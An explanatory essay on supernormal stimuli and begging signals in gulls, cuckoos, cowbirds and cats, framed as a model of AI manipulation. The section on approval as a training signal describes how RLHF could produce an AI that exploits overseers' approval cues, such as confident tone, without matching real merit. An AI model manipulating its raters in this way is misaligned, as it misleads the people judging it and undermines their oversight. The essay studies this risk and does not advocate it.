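# Supernormal stimuli and baby schema as a model of how AI systems could manipulate their overseers

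## What is a supernormal stimulus, and when does a signal count as manipulation?

A supernormal stimulus draws a stronger response than the natural object for which the response evolved or was learned. Ethologists, biologists who study animal behaviour, described the effect in gulls in the mid-twentieth century, and later researchers found it in fish, frogs, insects and people. An animal that responds to a few features of an object can end up caring for the wrong thing. Birds that feed a cuckoo chick are the standard example, and the appeal of infant-like faces to human adults may be a milder one.

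The idea bears on artificial intelligence because developers train many AI systems on approval. People, or programs that predict what people will like, judge the output, and training makes highly rated output more common. If those judges also respond to a few features, training may produce the features without the quality they usually accompany. The animal experiments provide concepts for examining this possibility, but they have often been simplified in retelling, so the details matter.

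### Sign stimuli and the red rod

The Dutch ethologist Niko Tinbergen (1948), in *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study*, argued that an animal's innate behaviour responds to only a small part of what it perceives. This part is called a sign stimulus, a feature of an object or another animal that triggers a particular response. Male three-spined sticklebacks, small fish that turn red underneath in spring, attack rival males that enter their territory. When Tinbergen and his colleagues put models into more than 20 territories, the owners attacked models with a red belly much more intensely than models without one, and accuracy of shape made little difference. A model with a red back had far less effect, so the position of the red mattered too.

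Each sign stimulus triggers one particular response, and a single object can carry sign stimuli for two conflicting responses. Tinbergen gave a herring gull a wooden egg of normal size and shape, painted bright red. The shape triggered sitting and the colour triggered pecking, so the bird kept starting to sit down and then breaking off to peck at the egg.

Sign stimuli for the same response add up, which Tinbergen called heterogeneous summation. A model that lacks one feature can make up for it with more of another, so an animal's response to a model without some feature does not show that the feature is unimportant. To test whether the feature matters, the experimenter has to compare two models that differ only in that feature.

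The best-known supernormal stimulus comes from experiments with gull chicks. An adult herring gull has a yellow bill with a red spot near the tip of the lower half. When a chick pecks at the bill, the parent brings up food. In 1950 Tinbergen and A. C. Perdeck reported that the most effective model they had used to get newly hatched chicks to peck was a long, thin red rod with three white bands near the tip, which looked nothing like a gull's head.

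Tinbergen and Perdeck did not test the difference statistically. Ross-Smith (2009) did, in a closely related species, in *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus*. In one experiment, 31 incubator-hatched chicks pecked the rod an average of 21.7 times per 30 seconds, against 17.1 for a card model of an adult head. In another, the rod drew twice as many pecks as the head, 20.9 against 10.4. In a third, the difference was not significant, at 22.0 against 20.1. Most of the other models in the third experiment shared at least three features with the rod, and Ross-Smith suggests that they raised the chicks' pecking at everything. Tinbergen had warned in 1948 that a strong model leaves the animal readier to respond, so a weak model shown after it looks more effective than it is. The effect is real, but its size depends a good deal on what else the chick has just seen.

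Ross-Smith also tested the rod's features separately by adding them one at a time to the model head. White bands alone raised pecking from 10.4 to 17.1. Red raised it to 13.9, a gain too small to be statistically significant, while extra length and thinness had almost no effect. The four gains add up to about 11 pecks, close to the 10.5-peck difference between the complete rod and the head, as summation predicts. Rods 3 to 4.5 millimetres thick worked best, and chicks pecked less at rods of 10 or 12 millimetres than at the 4.5-millimetre one, so exaggerating a feature in the preferred direction need not keep increasing the response.

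It is still unclear why chicks prefer the rod. Tinbergen and Perdeck supposed that a chick crouching under its parent sees the bill from below, where it looks narrow and the spot looks long, but chicks pecked Ross-Smith's model of that view no more than the ordinary profile. The evidence fits somewhat better with the idea that the rod resembles food. When offered different foods, chicks favoured items that shared the rod's stripes, colour or thinness, and worms and small fish have some of these features. Ross-Smith also cites Conover and Miller's earlier finding that chicks peep at model heads but stay fairly quiet in front of rods, even while pecking hard. The preference may also be just a by-product of the chick's nervous system. If the food explanation is right, the rod is not an exaggerated parent, and an animal's strong response to a feature is poor evidence of what it takes the feature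 to be.

### The oversized eggs

Gerard Baerends, a pupil of Tinbergen, and his colleague R. H. Drent studied how herring gulls recognise eggs. *L'univers du goéland argenté (Larus argentatus)* (Ruwet, 1999) reports that their group at Groningen spent twelve breeding seasons on the species between 1951 and 1974. The group tested birds with pairs of artificial eggs. A gull that finds an egg outside its nest will roll it back in, so the researchers measured preference by which model the bird chose to retrieve.

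Among model eggs between half and twice the normal length, the gulls were more likely to retrieve the larger ones. They also had a weaker tendency to prefer normal size, which Baerends and Drent attributed to fear of the biggest models. The gulls preferred a green background to brown, although brown is closer to the usual colour of their eggs, and they preferred many small, dark speckles to a few large ones. The effects of size, shape, colour and speckling added up. The gulls clearly preferred a green, densely speckled model of normal proportions, one and a half times the size of a real egg, to real eggs. But models painted to imitate real eggs did worse than real eggs, presumably because they lacked something, and the researchers never adequately explained what.

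The University of Groningen's *Baerends' eggs*, a museum page about the roughly two hundred fake eggs that Baerends decorated, gives the popular account that gulls care little about spots or colour and choose eggs by size and shape. By discounting spots and colour, this account leaves out half of what made the winning model supernormal.

### How the story of the red spot changed

The story of the red spot on the gull's bill also changed in the retelling, this time by Tinbergen himself. When he left Leiden for Oxford, he left behind data sheets and cardboard models from the early experiments. Machteld (2013), a former student of the Leiden biologist Carel ten Cate, recounts that these eventually reached ten Cate. He compared the sheets with Tinbergen's publications and found that the later the account, the further it departed from the data. Tinbergen's descriptions of when and how he had done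 the experiment, and of its results, had changed.

The original experiment used model heads with yellow bills and patches of different colours. Chicks pecked more at the black patch than at the red one. Tinbergen came to blame his procedure. He had shown the red-patched model more often than any other, and the chicks might have tired of it, so he adjusted the figures to correct for this. He later described an experiment in which every model appeared equally often, but he had never carried it out.

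ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues (2009), in *Tinbergen revisited*, ran both versions with replicas of the models. With red shown most often, as in the original, red again failed to come first. With all models shown equally often, red came first and the others kept their order. Interest in the red model had indeed fallen off disproportionately when chicks saw it more often. Tinbergen's guess about his own error was therefore a good one. For some sixty years, though, readers took a correction for a measurement.

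*Nature* reported the affair under the headline "Classical behavioural studies flawed". In a passage that *Taking science on faith* (2009) reproduces, it likened the study to an anecdote that grew "slightly more legendary" with each telling. Textbooks have gone further than Tinbergen did. Macmillan's *Ethologists focused on the behavior of animals in their natural environment* describes the red dot as necessary for pecking. Yet in a small test from 1937 that Tinbergen cited, two chicks pecked 26 times at a head without a red patch, compared with 66 times at a head with one.

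The most quoted demonstration of a sign stimulus therefore supports a weaker claim than people usually draw from it. Chicks favour red under fair conditions, but overexposure is enough to reverse the result. The banded rod result is not affected, because it came from a separate experiment.

### Sender, receiver and manipulation

Unlike a cardboard or wooden model, a living thing often has a stake in how a gull responds to it. Biologists therefore distinguish the sender, the party that shows a signal, from the receiver, the party whose behaviour the signal changes. A sender can exploit a supernormal stimulus because of receiver bias, a tendency to respond to some features more strongly than the information they carry warrants. The chick's preference for white bands is a likely example, since no adult gull's bill has them.

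Ross-Smith reviews two explanations of inborn biases. The first is that selection tunes an animal's senses to the limited set of objects its ancestors met. Its response to anything else is left to chance, so a bias can stay hidden until the animal meets something new. The second is that a preference may carry over from another task. Females of several fish species favour red mates, perhaps because red marks nutritious food. Animals can also learn a bias, as in what psychologists call peak shift. An animal rewarded for responding to one colour of light but not another may later respond most to a third colour, which is further from the unrewarded colour than the rewarded one is.

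Richard Dawkins and John Krebs built a general theory of signals around the sender. As Billings and Blumstein (2019) paraphrase their 1978 definition in *Communication*, an animal communicates when it acts on a receiver's senses in a way that selection appears to have shaped, and the receiver's behaviour changes to the sender's advantage. The definition requires neither information nor intention. Krebs and Dawkins (1984), in *Animal signals*, added the receiver's side, which they called mind-reading. A dog that bares its teeth is likely to bite, and an animal that notices the teeth can get away in time. But the animal's sensitivity to such clues also lets a sender influence it, by giving the sender, in their phrase, "a key" to the animal's nervous system.

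When the sender's and receiver's interests conflict, the theory predicts an arms race in which senders exaggerate their signals and receivers evolve what Hurd, in an encyclopedia article on honest signals, calls "sales resistance". When their interests coincide, signals should become inconspicuous and take little effort to produce, because the receiver doesn't need persuading.

In a narrow sense, a sender manipulates a receiver when three conditions hold: (1) the signal changes the receiver's behaviour, (2) the change benefits the sender but leaves the receiver worse off than if it had ignored the signal, and (3) the sender has the signal because it produced such changes in the past. Benefit to the sender alone is too loose a test. A gull chick that pecks its parent's bill gains a meal, but the parent gains too, because it is feeding its own offspring. The third condition rules out accidents,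 such as a stone that happens to look like an egg.

The rival tradition holds that signals are mostly honest, meaning that a signal's strength tracks the quality it advertises. Amotz Zahavi argued in 1975 that signals stay honest because they burden the signaller, and a weak animal cannot bear the burden of a strong animal's display. The gull's red spot may be an honest signal to other adults. Its colour depends on carotenoids, pigments that birds must get from food, and Ross-Smith cites a study of great black-backed gulls in which females with more intensely coloured spots laid larger eggs and larger clutches. The two views are partly compatible, because receivers that lost on average by responding to a signal would tend to evolve to stop responding. A manipulative signal therefore usually exploits a response that benefits the receiver most of the time.

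In everyday speech, manipulation normally implies that the manipulator meant to do it, or at least knew what they were doing. Biologists require neither. The everyday definition would exclude the cuckoo chick, whose begging works even if the chick has no idea what it does to the host. Applied to an AI system, that definition would require evidence about the system's goals as well as its behaviour, and such evidence is hard to get. The biological definition is easier to test, since an observer can measure effects, gains and losses, and can often reconstruct how a signal arose. But an AI system could manipulate people in the biological sense without planning to deceive anyone, so finding such manipulation would not show that it had such a plan. From here on, "manipulation" has the biological sense unless intent is explicitly mentioned.

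### Approval as a training signal

A large language model first learns to predict text. Developers then commonly refine it by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains it to produce outputs that people, or a model of their judgements, rate highly. Usually, people compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. They cannot read all the answers that training requires, so developers use their choices to train a reward model, a second model that predicts human ratings. The difference between the scores it gives two answers corresponds to the chance that a person would prefer the higher-scoring one. Equal scores mean even odds, and in the standard formula a one-point difference means a chance of about 73 per cent. The language model then produces answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The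 overseer is whoever judges the answers, whether a human rater, a user or another model.

Overseers are meant to reward merit, such as correctness or real usefulness, but their approval doesn't always match it. An approval cue is a feature that raises an overseer's approval when merit is held fixed. For example, if two answers to a sum contain the same mistake and overseers rate the more confident-sounding one higher, confidence is an approval cue for them. As in Tinbergen's rule about models, the comparison is informative only if the answers differ in nothing else that matters. Relying on such a cue can be reasonable, because confident people are often right, just as a thing with a red spot near a gull's nest is usually a parent.

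Calling an approval cue a supernormal stimulus is a stronger claim. The exaggerated cue would have to win more approval than real quality does, so that a poor answer with the cue beat a good answer without it. Manipulation in the biological sense would also require that the overseer was worse off for responding to the cue, and that training had favoured the cue because it won approval.

Training an AI on its overseers' approval could in principle produce what natural selection produced in these animals, a sender whose features draw a response that the receiver would be better off withholding. Natural selection has no foresight and keeps whatever features led to more surviving young. RLHF keeps whatever features led to higher scores, and the scores reflect merit only as far as the overseer can detect it. Whether training on approval actually produces such a sender depends on how the overseers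 judge and on what the training changes.

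## How does a cuckoo chick get a host to feed it?

The common cuckoo is a brood parasite, meaning that other species, its hosts, raise its young. In Europe the hosts are small songbirds such as reed warblers, dunnocks and robins. A female cuckoo lays one egg in a host's nest. The chick hatches early and, still naked and blind, pushes the other eggs and any chicks out of the nest. The hosts then feed it for about 20 days in the nest and two more weeks after it leaves, even as it grows to six times their weight.

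These hosts will accept almost any chick they find in the nest, but a cuckoo chick also has to get them to bring enough food. Parents normally bring much less food to a single chick than to a brood, yet a lone cuckoo gets about as much as a brood. Experiments with reed warblers have traced much of its success to the sound it makes. An old explanation is instead that the chick's bulk and bright red mouth are supernormal stimuli that the hosts can't resist.

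### The loudspeaker experiment

Nicholas Davies, Rebecca Kilner and David Noble published the key experiment in 1998, and Davies (1999) reviews it in *Cuckoos and cowbirds versus hosts*. They first tested the effect of size by replacing the brood in reed warbler nests with a single blackbird or song thrush chick that weighed as much as a young cuckoo. The warblers accepted the chick but brought it far less food than a cuckoo gets, about as much as they would bring one chick of their own.

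The cuckoo's begging call is a rapid "si-si-si-si" that sounds to people like several chicks at once. A cuckoo chick made about 5.6 calls a second, compared with 3.6 for a whole brood of reed warblers and about one for a blackbird or thrush chick. The researchers therefore put a loudspeaker beside a lone blackbird or thrush chick in a reed warbler nest. When they played the calls of either a cuckoo or a reed warbler brood, the warblers fed the chick as much as they would have fed a cuckoo.

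The researchers also played recordings at nests that held ordinary broods, to test whether any extra noise would have the same effect. The calls of one reed warbler chick made no difference to feeding, while the calls of a cuckoo or a brood increased it. Since only the sound changed, this is good evidence that the call itself makes hosts bring more food.

### How reed warblers decide how much to bring

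A begging chick calls and shows its gape, the brightly coloured inside of its open mouth. *Signals of need in parent-offspring communication* (Kilner, Noble and Davies, 1999) found that reed warbler parents set their feeding rate by the total area of gape they see and the rate of calling they hear, which together reveal the brood's need more accurately than either does alone. The hosts apply the same rule to a cuckoo chick. Its single gape shows less area than the gapes of four reed warbler chicks, but it makes up the difference by calling fast.

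As a simplified example, suppose a pair of warblers makes three feeding trips an hour for each warbler-sized gape, plus three more for each call per second. Suppose also that a cuckoo or blackbird chick's gape has twice the area of a warbler chick's. These figures are invented, and chosen so that the cuckoo gets as many trips as a warbler brood, but the call rates are measured.

| In the nest | Gape area (in warbler gapes) | Calls per second | Feeding trips per hour |
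|---|---|---|---|
| Four reed warblers | 4 | 3.6 | 12 + 10.8 = 22.8 |
| One blackbird | 2 | 1 | 6 + 3 = 9 |
| One cuckoo, if it called only as fast as the brood | 2 | 3.6 | 6 + 10.8 = 16.8 |
| One cuckoo at its real call rate | 2 | 5.6 | 6 + 16.8 = 22.8 |

A cuckoo chick has to call faster than a host brood to get as much food, because its gape area is half the brood's. If it only matched the brood's calling, the hosts would make six fewer feeding trips.

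### Is the call supernormal?

A cuckoo chick could in principle get more food than it does. Reed warblers will work harder, at least for a while, if researchers add extra chicks to their brood, but they feed a cuckoo at about the same rate as an average brood. Davies suggests that a chick gains nothing by making its hosts work at a pace they haven't evolved to sustain, since it depends on them for weeks. Kilner and Davies (1999), in *How selfish is a cuckoo chick?*, found that cuckoos grew about as fast as a brood of four reed warblers, and more slowly than a blackbird chick. They concluded that a cuckoo has to exaggerate its call just to get adequate care.

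Whether the cuckoo chick counts as a supernormal stimulus therefore depends on the comparison. It gets far more food than a single reed warbler chick, but no more than a normal brood, even though its call rate is exaggerated. It still manipulates its hosts in the biological sense, because they spend weeks feeding it and raise none of their own young. A sender can exploit a receiver by combining the usual signals in an unusual mixture, even if none of them is irresistible.

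It is also unclear whether the host hears the call as several chicks or as one extremely hungry chick. Blair (2024), in *Begging Call Mimicry and Host Manipulation by Brood-Parasitic Honeyguides*, points out that the well-known experiments did not distinguish between these possibilities. There is an evolutionary argument for several chicks. A parent gains little by feeding one chick more than it can use, so its response to a single chick should level off sooner than its response to four.

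Honeyguides, however, do not seem to imitate a brood. Greater and lesser honeyguides are African brood parasites that kill the host's chicks and then receive as much food as a whole brood. Blair found that their calls match those of a single host chick. The honeyguides' calls were not significantly rougher than the hosts', which counts against the idea that they use a rougher sound to signal greater need. A playback experiment at black-collared barbet nests tested one related feature of the call and also found no clear sign of an effect. How honeyguides obtain so much food is still unexplained.

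### Other ways to win food

Rojas Ripari and colleagues (2021), in *Tricking Parents*, reviewed the research on parasitic chicks and grouped their methods into four mechanisms, which can occur together:

- **Mimicry:** the chick looks or sounds like the host's own young.
- **Begging exaggeration:** the chick amplifies signals that host chicks also give, as the common cuckoo does with its call rate.
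- **Host-attuned calls:** the chick adjusts its calls to suit whichever species is raising it.
- **Sensory exploitation:** the chick displays a feature that host chicks lack but that parents respond to anyway.

Mimicry can protect a chick from rejection and affect how much food the chick gets. The pin-tailed whydah, an African finch, grows up beside the chicks of the common waxbill and shares their mouth markings and calls. When researchers moved whydah chicks to the nests of a different finch, the foster parents fed them less than their own young, and fewer survived. Some related parasites have larger mouth spots or longer calls than the chicks they imitate. These could be supernormal versions of the host chicks' signals, but Rojas Ripari and colleagues say the idea still needs testing.

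The clearest example of an added feature is in Horsfield's hawk-cuckoo, an Asian species whose chick also grows up alone. The chick has a patch of bare yellow skin under each wing, and it raises and shakes its wings as it begs. When Keita Tanaka and Keisuke Ueda dyed the patches black, the hosts, red-flanked bush robins, brought less food. The robins sometimes tried to feed the patches, which suggests that they mistook the patches for extra gapes. Tanaka and Ueda proposed that the patches solve the same problem as the common cuckoo's call, but silently, which would help where predators take many nests. That comparison is plausible but untested, and many non-parasitic birds also shake their wings when they beg.

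Great spotted cuckoos, which often grow up alongside magpie chicks, have white projections called papillae on the roof of the mouth. In a 1995 experiment, Manuel Soler and colleagues covered the papillae with red paint, the colour of a magpie chick's mouth, and compared the same cuckoos with and without the paint. When the papillae were hidden, the parents brought less food to the nest, and the cuckoos lost their advantage over the magpie chicks. The papillae work even though magpie chicks have nothing like them, just as the white bands on the rod worked on gull chicks even though a parent gull's bill has none.

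The shiny cowbird, a South American brood parasite with more than a hundred host species, has a long, trembling begging call made of repeated syllables. House wren chicks, which often share a nest with it, make simple chips. In *Host manipulation via begging call structure in the brood-parasitic shiny cowbird*, Gloag and Kacelnik (2013) played both calls, at the same rate and loudness, to wrens with unparasitised broods. The parents brought more food during the cowbird calls than during the wren calls. Further tests suggested that this was because the wrens responded to each syllable as if it were a complete wren call, so one cowbird call had the effect of several.

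Gloag and Kacelnik then repeated the experiment with great tits, a species with no history of brood parasitism, and got much the same response. The cowbird's call therefore seems to exploit a receiver bias that many birds share and that did not evolve through contact with cowbirds. But baywings, South American birds that also raise cowbirds, lack this bias. They brought no more food during shiny cowbird calls than during silence, though they did respond to the calls of their own chicks and to those of the screaming cowbird, a parasite that specialises in baywings and sounds like them.

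### Signals that fail

In *The Selfish Gene* (1976), Richard Dawkins suggested that the cuckoo's red gape might act on a host's nervous system almost like a drug. Noble, Davies and colleagues tested the idea in *The red gape of the nestling cuckoo* (1999) by artificially reddening the gapes of host chicks. Robins, dunnocks and reed warblers gave these chicks no more food than the others. Rojas Ripari and colleagues think the question deserves another look, because the experimenters judged the colour by human eyes and birds see colour differently. Red might also make a chick easier to find in a dark nest. But some cuckoos that raise their own young have red gapes too, so the colour may simply be inherited from a common ancestor.

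The cuckoo's call doesn't work on every host either. In *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care*, Tian, Han and colleagues (2025) played recorded begging calls for an hour at a time to barn swallows in north-eastern China, where cuckoos use swallow nests only occasionally. Male swallows visited their chicks less often during cuckoo calls than during swallow calls or silence, although the researchers had expected cuckoo calls to increase feeding. Females also fed their chicks less during the calls of cuckoos raised by oriental reed warblers, the usual local host.

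The experiment has some weaknesses. The recording of a swallow-raised cuckoo came from a single chick, and the cuckoo recordings were about 3.5 and 6 decibels quieter than the swallow one. Lower volume can't easily explain why feeding was lower than in silence, though the silent hour always came first, which may have affected the comparison. At the least, the study doesn't support the idea that the call is supernormal for birds in general.

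Cuckoo chicks also call while their hosts are away. When researchers played these calls at the nests of great reed warblers, the parents visited more often but brought smaller prey, and the total amount of food did not rise.

A third case comes from the brown-headed cowbird, a North American parasite. In *Mismatched begging displays between foreign and host offspring reduce brood parasite fitness*, Rivers, Blundell and Rothstein (2014) put single cowbird chicks in the nests of Bell's vireos, a small host. In other vireo nests they put single chicks of the red-winged blackbird, a close relative of the cowbird that is not a parasite. Chicks of both species called at least as fast as a brood of four vireos, but the parents brought them significantly less food than they brought such a brood. The cowbirds were 19 per cent lighter in the end than those that grew up beside two chicks of a larger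 host, the dickcissel.

In nests with vireo chicks, the feeding rate rose closely with both call rate and gape area, but in nests with a foreign chick it followed neither. Part of this contrast may come from the design, since the vireo broods ranged from one to four chicks and every foreign chick was alone. Still, fast calling clearly did not make up for having only one gape, whereas it does for a cuckoo in a reed warbler's nest. Rivers and colleagues suggest that vireos respond to the structure of their own chicks' calls, which are lower in pitch than the foreign chicks'. The foreign chicks' mouths also differed in colour from those of vireo chicks.

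### Size and competition in shared nests

Cowbird and great spotted cuckoo chicks often share the nest with the host's chicks, so they have to compete for any extra food their begging brings. In a 2015 study of great spotted cuckoos in carrion crow nests, Diana Bolopo and colleagues found that the cuckoos' intense begging made the crows bring more food, but that the larger crow chicks benefited from it.

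Cowbird chicks usually do well in shared nests, mainly because they are big. They tend to hatch earlier than the host's chicks and outgrow them, and parents favour the chick that reaches highest, whatever its species. Dearborn (1998) studied brown-headed cowbirds in indigo bunting nests and found no sign that novel begging behaviour explained their share of the food. A 2019 study of shiny cowbirds in house wren nests also attributed their success to size, although Gloag and Kacelnik had shown in playback experiments that the cowbird's call prompts wrens to bring more food. These findings are compatible because the playbacks measured how much food came to the nest, while the 2019 study measured which chicks ate it.

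This may also explain why host chicks don't all call like cuckoos. A reed warbler chick that called at a cuckoo's rate would spend the extra energy and bear the extra risk from predators alone, but would share the extra food with its siblings, whereas a cuckoo with the nest to itself gets all the extra food.

Even when a parasite begs intensely, it may not have evolved the habit for parasitism. Rivers, Blundell and colleagues (2013), in *The exaggerated begging behaviour of an obligate avian brood parasite*, raised parasitic cowbirds and non-parasitic red-winged blackbirds under identical conditions, either alone in vireo nests or beside two chicks in dickcissel nests. On the fifth day after hatching, they took the chicks to a laboratory, fed them, and then tapped the nest every ten minutes for 90 minutes to imitate a parent's arrival. The blackbirds begged as hard as the cowbirds or harder.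 After 90 minutes without food, blackbirds from dickcissel nests gave an average of 20.7 calls in 15 seconds, against 6.9 for cowbirds. They were also louder, although each cowbird call lasted longer.

Rivers and colleagues offer three explanations. Cowbirds in that area often share a nest with siblings, so greedy begging would harm their relatives. The blackbirds were also underweight and may have needed food more. Finally, blackbird chicks normally compete fiercely, which may have favoured vigorous begging. Whichever is right, the comparison undermines the usual inference that loud begging evolved to deceive hosts. If cowbirds simply inherited their begging from ancestors that were not parasites, it can still exploit a host. But it doesn't meet the third condition for manipulation, which is that the sender has the signal because it exploited receivers in the past.

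General claims about parasitic chicks also rest on a small sample. Rojas Ripari and colleagues found relevant data on only 13 of the 101 bird species that depend entirely on other species to raise their young, and for most of those 13, only a few hosts had been studied. They consider the best-known case, the common cuckoo's rapid calling, to be the strongest evidence that exaggerated begging manipulates hosts.

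### Exaggerated begging still reflects hunger

In most experiments, parasitic chicks beg more when researchers withhold food and less after a meal. A parasite might be expected to beg at full strength all the time, because it usually has no relatives in the nest to harm and has no stake in its hosts' future. Kilner and Davies found that begging varied with hunger in common cuckoos, and Lichtenstein and Dearborn (2004) found the same in two species of cowbird. Rivers (2007) notes an exception, a 1993 study in which great spotted cuckoos kept begging hard after extra feeding, but a later experiment on the same species found that they begged less when full.

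Begging can therefore be exaggerated and still informative, just as the readings of a thermometer that is always ten degrees too high still rise and fall with the temperature. A host that responds to changes in a cuckoo chick's begging is tracking the chick's real hunger. Its mistake is feeding a chick that isn't its own, and better information about the chick's hunger would not correct that mistake.

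Researchers are less certain why parasites don't exaggerate all the time. Begging may harm the chick directly. Some experimental evidence suggests that parasitic chicks' calls attract predators, but researchers have had more trouble finding evidence that begging slows a chick's growth or damages its health.

### Do chicks learn which calls bring food?

The chick's signals described so far could all be products of natural selection over many generations. Some cuckoo chicks may also adjust their calls within a few days, according to how their hosts respond. This is the closest parallel in this literature to training an AI on approval, because the host's response would shape the signal.

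In 2006, Joah Madden and Davies tested whether common cuckoo chicks call differently depending on their host, and whether the difference affects how much they are fed. They moved cuckoo eggs and newly hatched chicks from reed warbler nests to the nests of dunnocks and robins. The chicks raised by dunnocks developed different calls from those raised by reed warblers, and sounded like cuckoos that had hatched naturally in dunnock nests. Madden and Davies then played both kinds of call at dunnock, reed warbler and robin nests that held a single blackbird or thrush chick. Dunnocks brought more food in response to the calls of dunnock-raised cuckoos, while reed warblers and robins responded more to the calls of cuckoos from reed warbler nests.

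Langmore, Maurer and colleagues (2008), in *Socially Acquired Host-Specific Mimicry and the Evolution of Host Races*, tracked how the begging calls of chicks changed in Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo, an Australian species. They moved cuckoo eggs from nests of its main host, the superb fairy-wren, to nests of a less common host, the buff-rumped thornbill. All the chicks started with a fairy-wren call. In the thornbill nests, their calls became more variable and within days resembled thornbill calls. Langmore and colleagues concluded that the host parents had shaped the calls. On this account, a chick tries out variations and keeps the ones that get it fed.

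The change in the calls is well documented, and *Re-evaluating vocal production learning in non-oscine birds*, a review of vocal learning in birds other than songbirds, treats it as a clear example of flexible call development. The evidence that food drives the change is weaker. As Rojas Ripari and colleagues point out, nobody had tested whether thornbills give more food to a chick that sounds like a thornbill. Neither this experiment nor Madden and Davies's controlled which calls were rewarded with food, so a chick might have copied sounds it heard around the nest or followed an inherited programme that the new surroundings triggered.

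Later work has also raised doubts about whether common cuckoo chicks call differently for different hosts. Butchart, Kilner and colleagues (2003) compared cuckoos that specialise in different hosts and found that they called at different rates, although the structure of their notes was the same. In 2020 Peter Samaš and colleagues compared cuckoos from the nests of reed warblers and great reed warblers, two of the hosts in that earlier study. After allowing for the chicks' age and sex, they found no difference in call rate or structure. In 2017 Soler compared cuckoos from the nests of three hosts and found that call rates varied more among chicks with the same host than between hosts, though his samples were small. Both results fit a simpler account, in which every cuckoo inherits an exaggerated call that works tolerably well on many hosts.

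But neither of these studies included dunnocks, the host for which Madden and Davies found the difference. Their result could hold for dunnocks even if cuckoo chicks sound alike in the nests of most other hosts. It needs to be replicated before it counts as strong evidence.

The evidence from other species is mixed. Great spotted cuckoos put more notes into each call in magpie nests than in crow nests, but they may just have been begging harder. *Host‐Specific Vocal Similarity in Fledgling Levaillant's Cuckoos and Babblers in West Africa* reports that young Levaillant's cuckoos sound like their main host but little or not at all like their less common hosts. Screaming cowbirds develop calls like those of baywings, their usual host, even when raised in another species' nest. An inherited call may be safer than a learned one for a parasite that nearly always has the same host.

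## How do cats and infant-like faces draw care from people?

Pet cats, like cuckoo chicks, depend on another species for food and call to get it. A host bird that recognised a cuckoo chick as a stranger could stop feeding it, but people can respond to an animal's infant-like features even when they know it is a cat or a puppy and not a baby. How strongly they respond, and whether the response goes beyond a feeling, is less certain than popular accounts suggest.

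### The cry in the purr

Some cats purr when they want food as well as when they are content. Karen McComb, a behavioural ecologist at the University of Sussex, has a cat that often woke her this way, according to Scientific American's *Manipulative meow*. *The cry embedded within the purr* (McComb, Taylor and colleagues, 2009) tested whether people hear a difference between the two kinds of purr. The team and several volunteer owners recorded ten cats purring, both while seeking food and at other times. The researchers then played the recordings to 50 people at equal loudness, so that listeners could not be reacting to a louder purr.

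Even people who had never owned a cat judged the food-seeking purrs more urgent and less pleasant. The difference was larger among cat owners, according to Why Evolution Is True's *A cat's "solicitation purr" contains a cry* (2015), a biologist's summary of the paper.

The food-seeking purrs contained an extra, higher-pitched component that peaked between 220 and 520 hertz. According to National Geographic's *Cats Use "Irresistible" Purr-Whine to Get Their Way*, a cat can make both sounds at once because it purrs by slowly vibrating the muscles beneath its vocal folds, which leaves the inner edges of the folds free to make the higher sound.

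The stronger this component was, the more urgent and unpleasant people found the purr. But the purrs could have differed in other ways too, so McComb and colleagues used a computer to rebuild the food-seeking purrs without the high component, and played the original and altered versions in pairs. Listeners found the altered purrs less urgent, but no more pleasant. The researchers suggested that the ordinary purring sound was also weaker in these recordings, which may have made them less pleasant. The experiment is good evidence that the high component makes a purr sound urgent, but it doesn't show that it makes a purr unpleasant.

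Popular accounts add three claims that the experiment did not test. One is that the purr works because it resembles a baby's cry. McComb and colleagues described the purr's high component as reminiscent of "a cry or meow" and suggested that it exploits mammals' sensitivity to sounds from their young. The main evidence for the resemblance is pitch. Isegoria's *Hungry cats mimic a baby's cry* (2009), a blog post, gives a range of 300 to 600 hertz for babies' cries, which overlaps with the component's range. But the component's range lies entirely within the 208 to 1,000 hertz that *Meows encode less individual information than purrs* (2025) gives for ordinary meows, so it might just be a quiet meow. The playback tests compared purrs only with other purrs, so they can't show whether listeners responded to the component as they would to an infant.

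The second claim is that cats learn to hide the cry in a purr. Discover's *Your Cat Controls You With an Un-Ignorable Purr* reports McComb's suggestion that they may learn this because open meowing is likely to get them thrown out of the bedroom. This is plausible, and not all cats use the purr, but the researchers did not follow any cats over time to see whether they learned it. The purr could also have evolved, if cats with more insistent purrs got more food and left more offspring. *Why Evolution Is True* proposes a comparison using kittens that people raised by hand, away from their mothers.

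The third claim is that the purr gets cats fed. The University of Sussex's *Research reveals how cats purrfect the art of exploitation* described a purr that "humans just can't ignore", but listeners in the experiment only rated recordings. Nobody measured whether owners fed their cats sooner, whereas the cuckoo researchers measured how much food the hosts brought.

Later studies of cats' calls have mostly looked at meows. In *What's in a Meow?* (2020), people listened to meows from cats that were waiting for food, isolated or having their fur brushed, and tried to identify the situation. They were generally poor at it, although experience with cats helped. A cat's call may therefore get a person's attention even when the person has little idea what the cat wants.

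People also find domestic cats' meows more pleasant than wildcats' meows, according to a study by Nicholas Nicastro described in *The Contextual Cat*. The same review cites the biologist John Bradshaw's view that cats try out different meows and keep the ones that work on their owner, much as some cuckoo chicks may do with their hosts. The 2025 study found that meows vary more in domestic cats than in wild ones, which fits this view but does not confirm it. If Nicastro and McComb are both right, cats can get help from people in two different ways, with a pleasant meow or with a purr that is hard to sleep through.

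It is still unclear whether the purr counts as manipulation in the biological sense. Based on listeners' ratings, the purr probably changes what owners do. It sometimes leaves them worse off, since an owner who gets up at five to feed a well-fed cat loses sleep, but one who forgot to fill the bowl probably doesn't mind the reminder. Nobody has established how cats acquire the purr, so it is also unclear whether they have it because it worked on people in the past.

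### Lorenz's list of infant features

In 1943, the Austrian ethologist Konrad Lorenz proposed that certain infant-like features trigger an urge to care for whatever has them. He called this set of features the *Kindchenschema*, or baby schema. Kawaguchi and Waller (2024), in *Lorenz's classic 'baby schema'*, went back to the German text, where Lorenz listed a large head, a domed forehead, large eyes set below the middle of the skull, short thick limbs, a rounded body, a soft and elastic surface, and chubby cheeks. He later added clumsy movement.

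Modern descriptions of baby schema usually add a small nose and mouth to Lorenz's list and leave out the body, the texture and the clumsiness. His well-known drawing shows the profiles of a child, a jerboa, a Pekinese dog and a robin beside those of a man, a hare, a hound and a golden oriole. Only the human pair compares young with adult. The other pairs show adults of related species or breeds, one of which people find cuter, though readers often think these pairs also compare young animals with adults.

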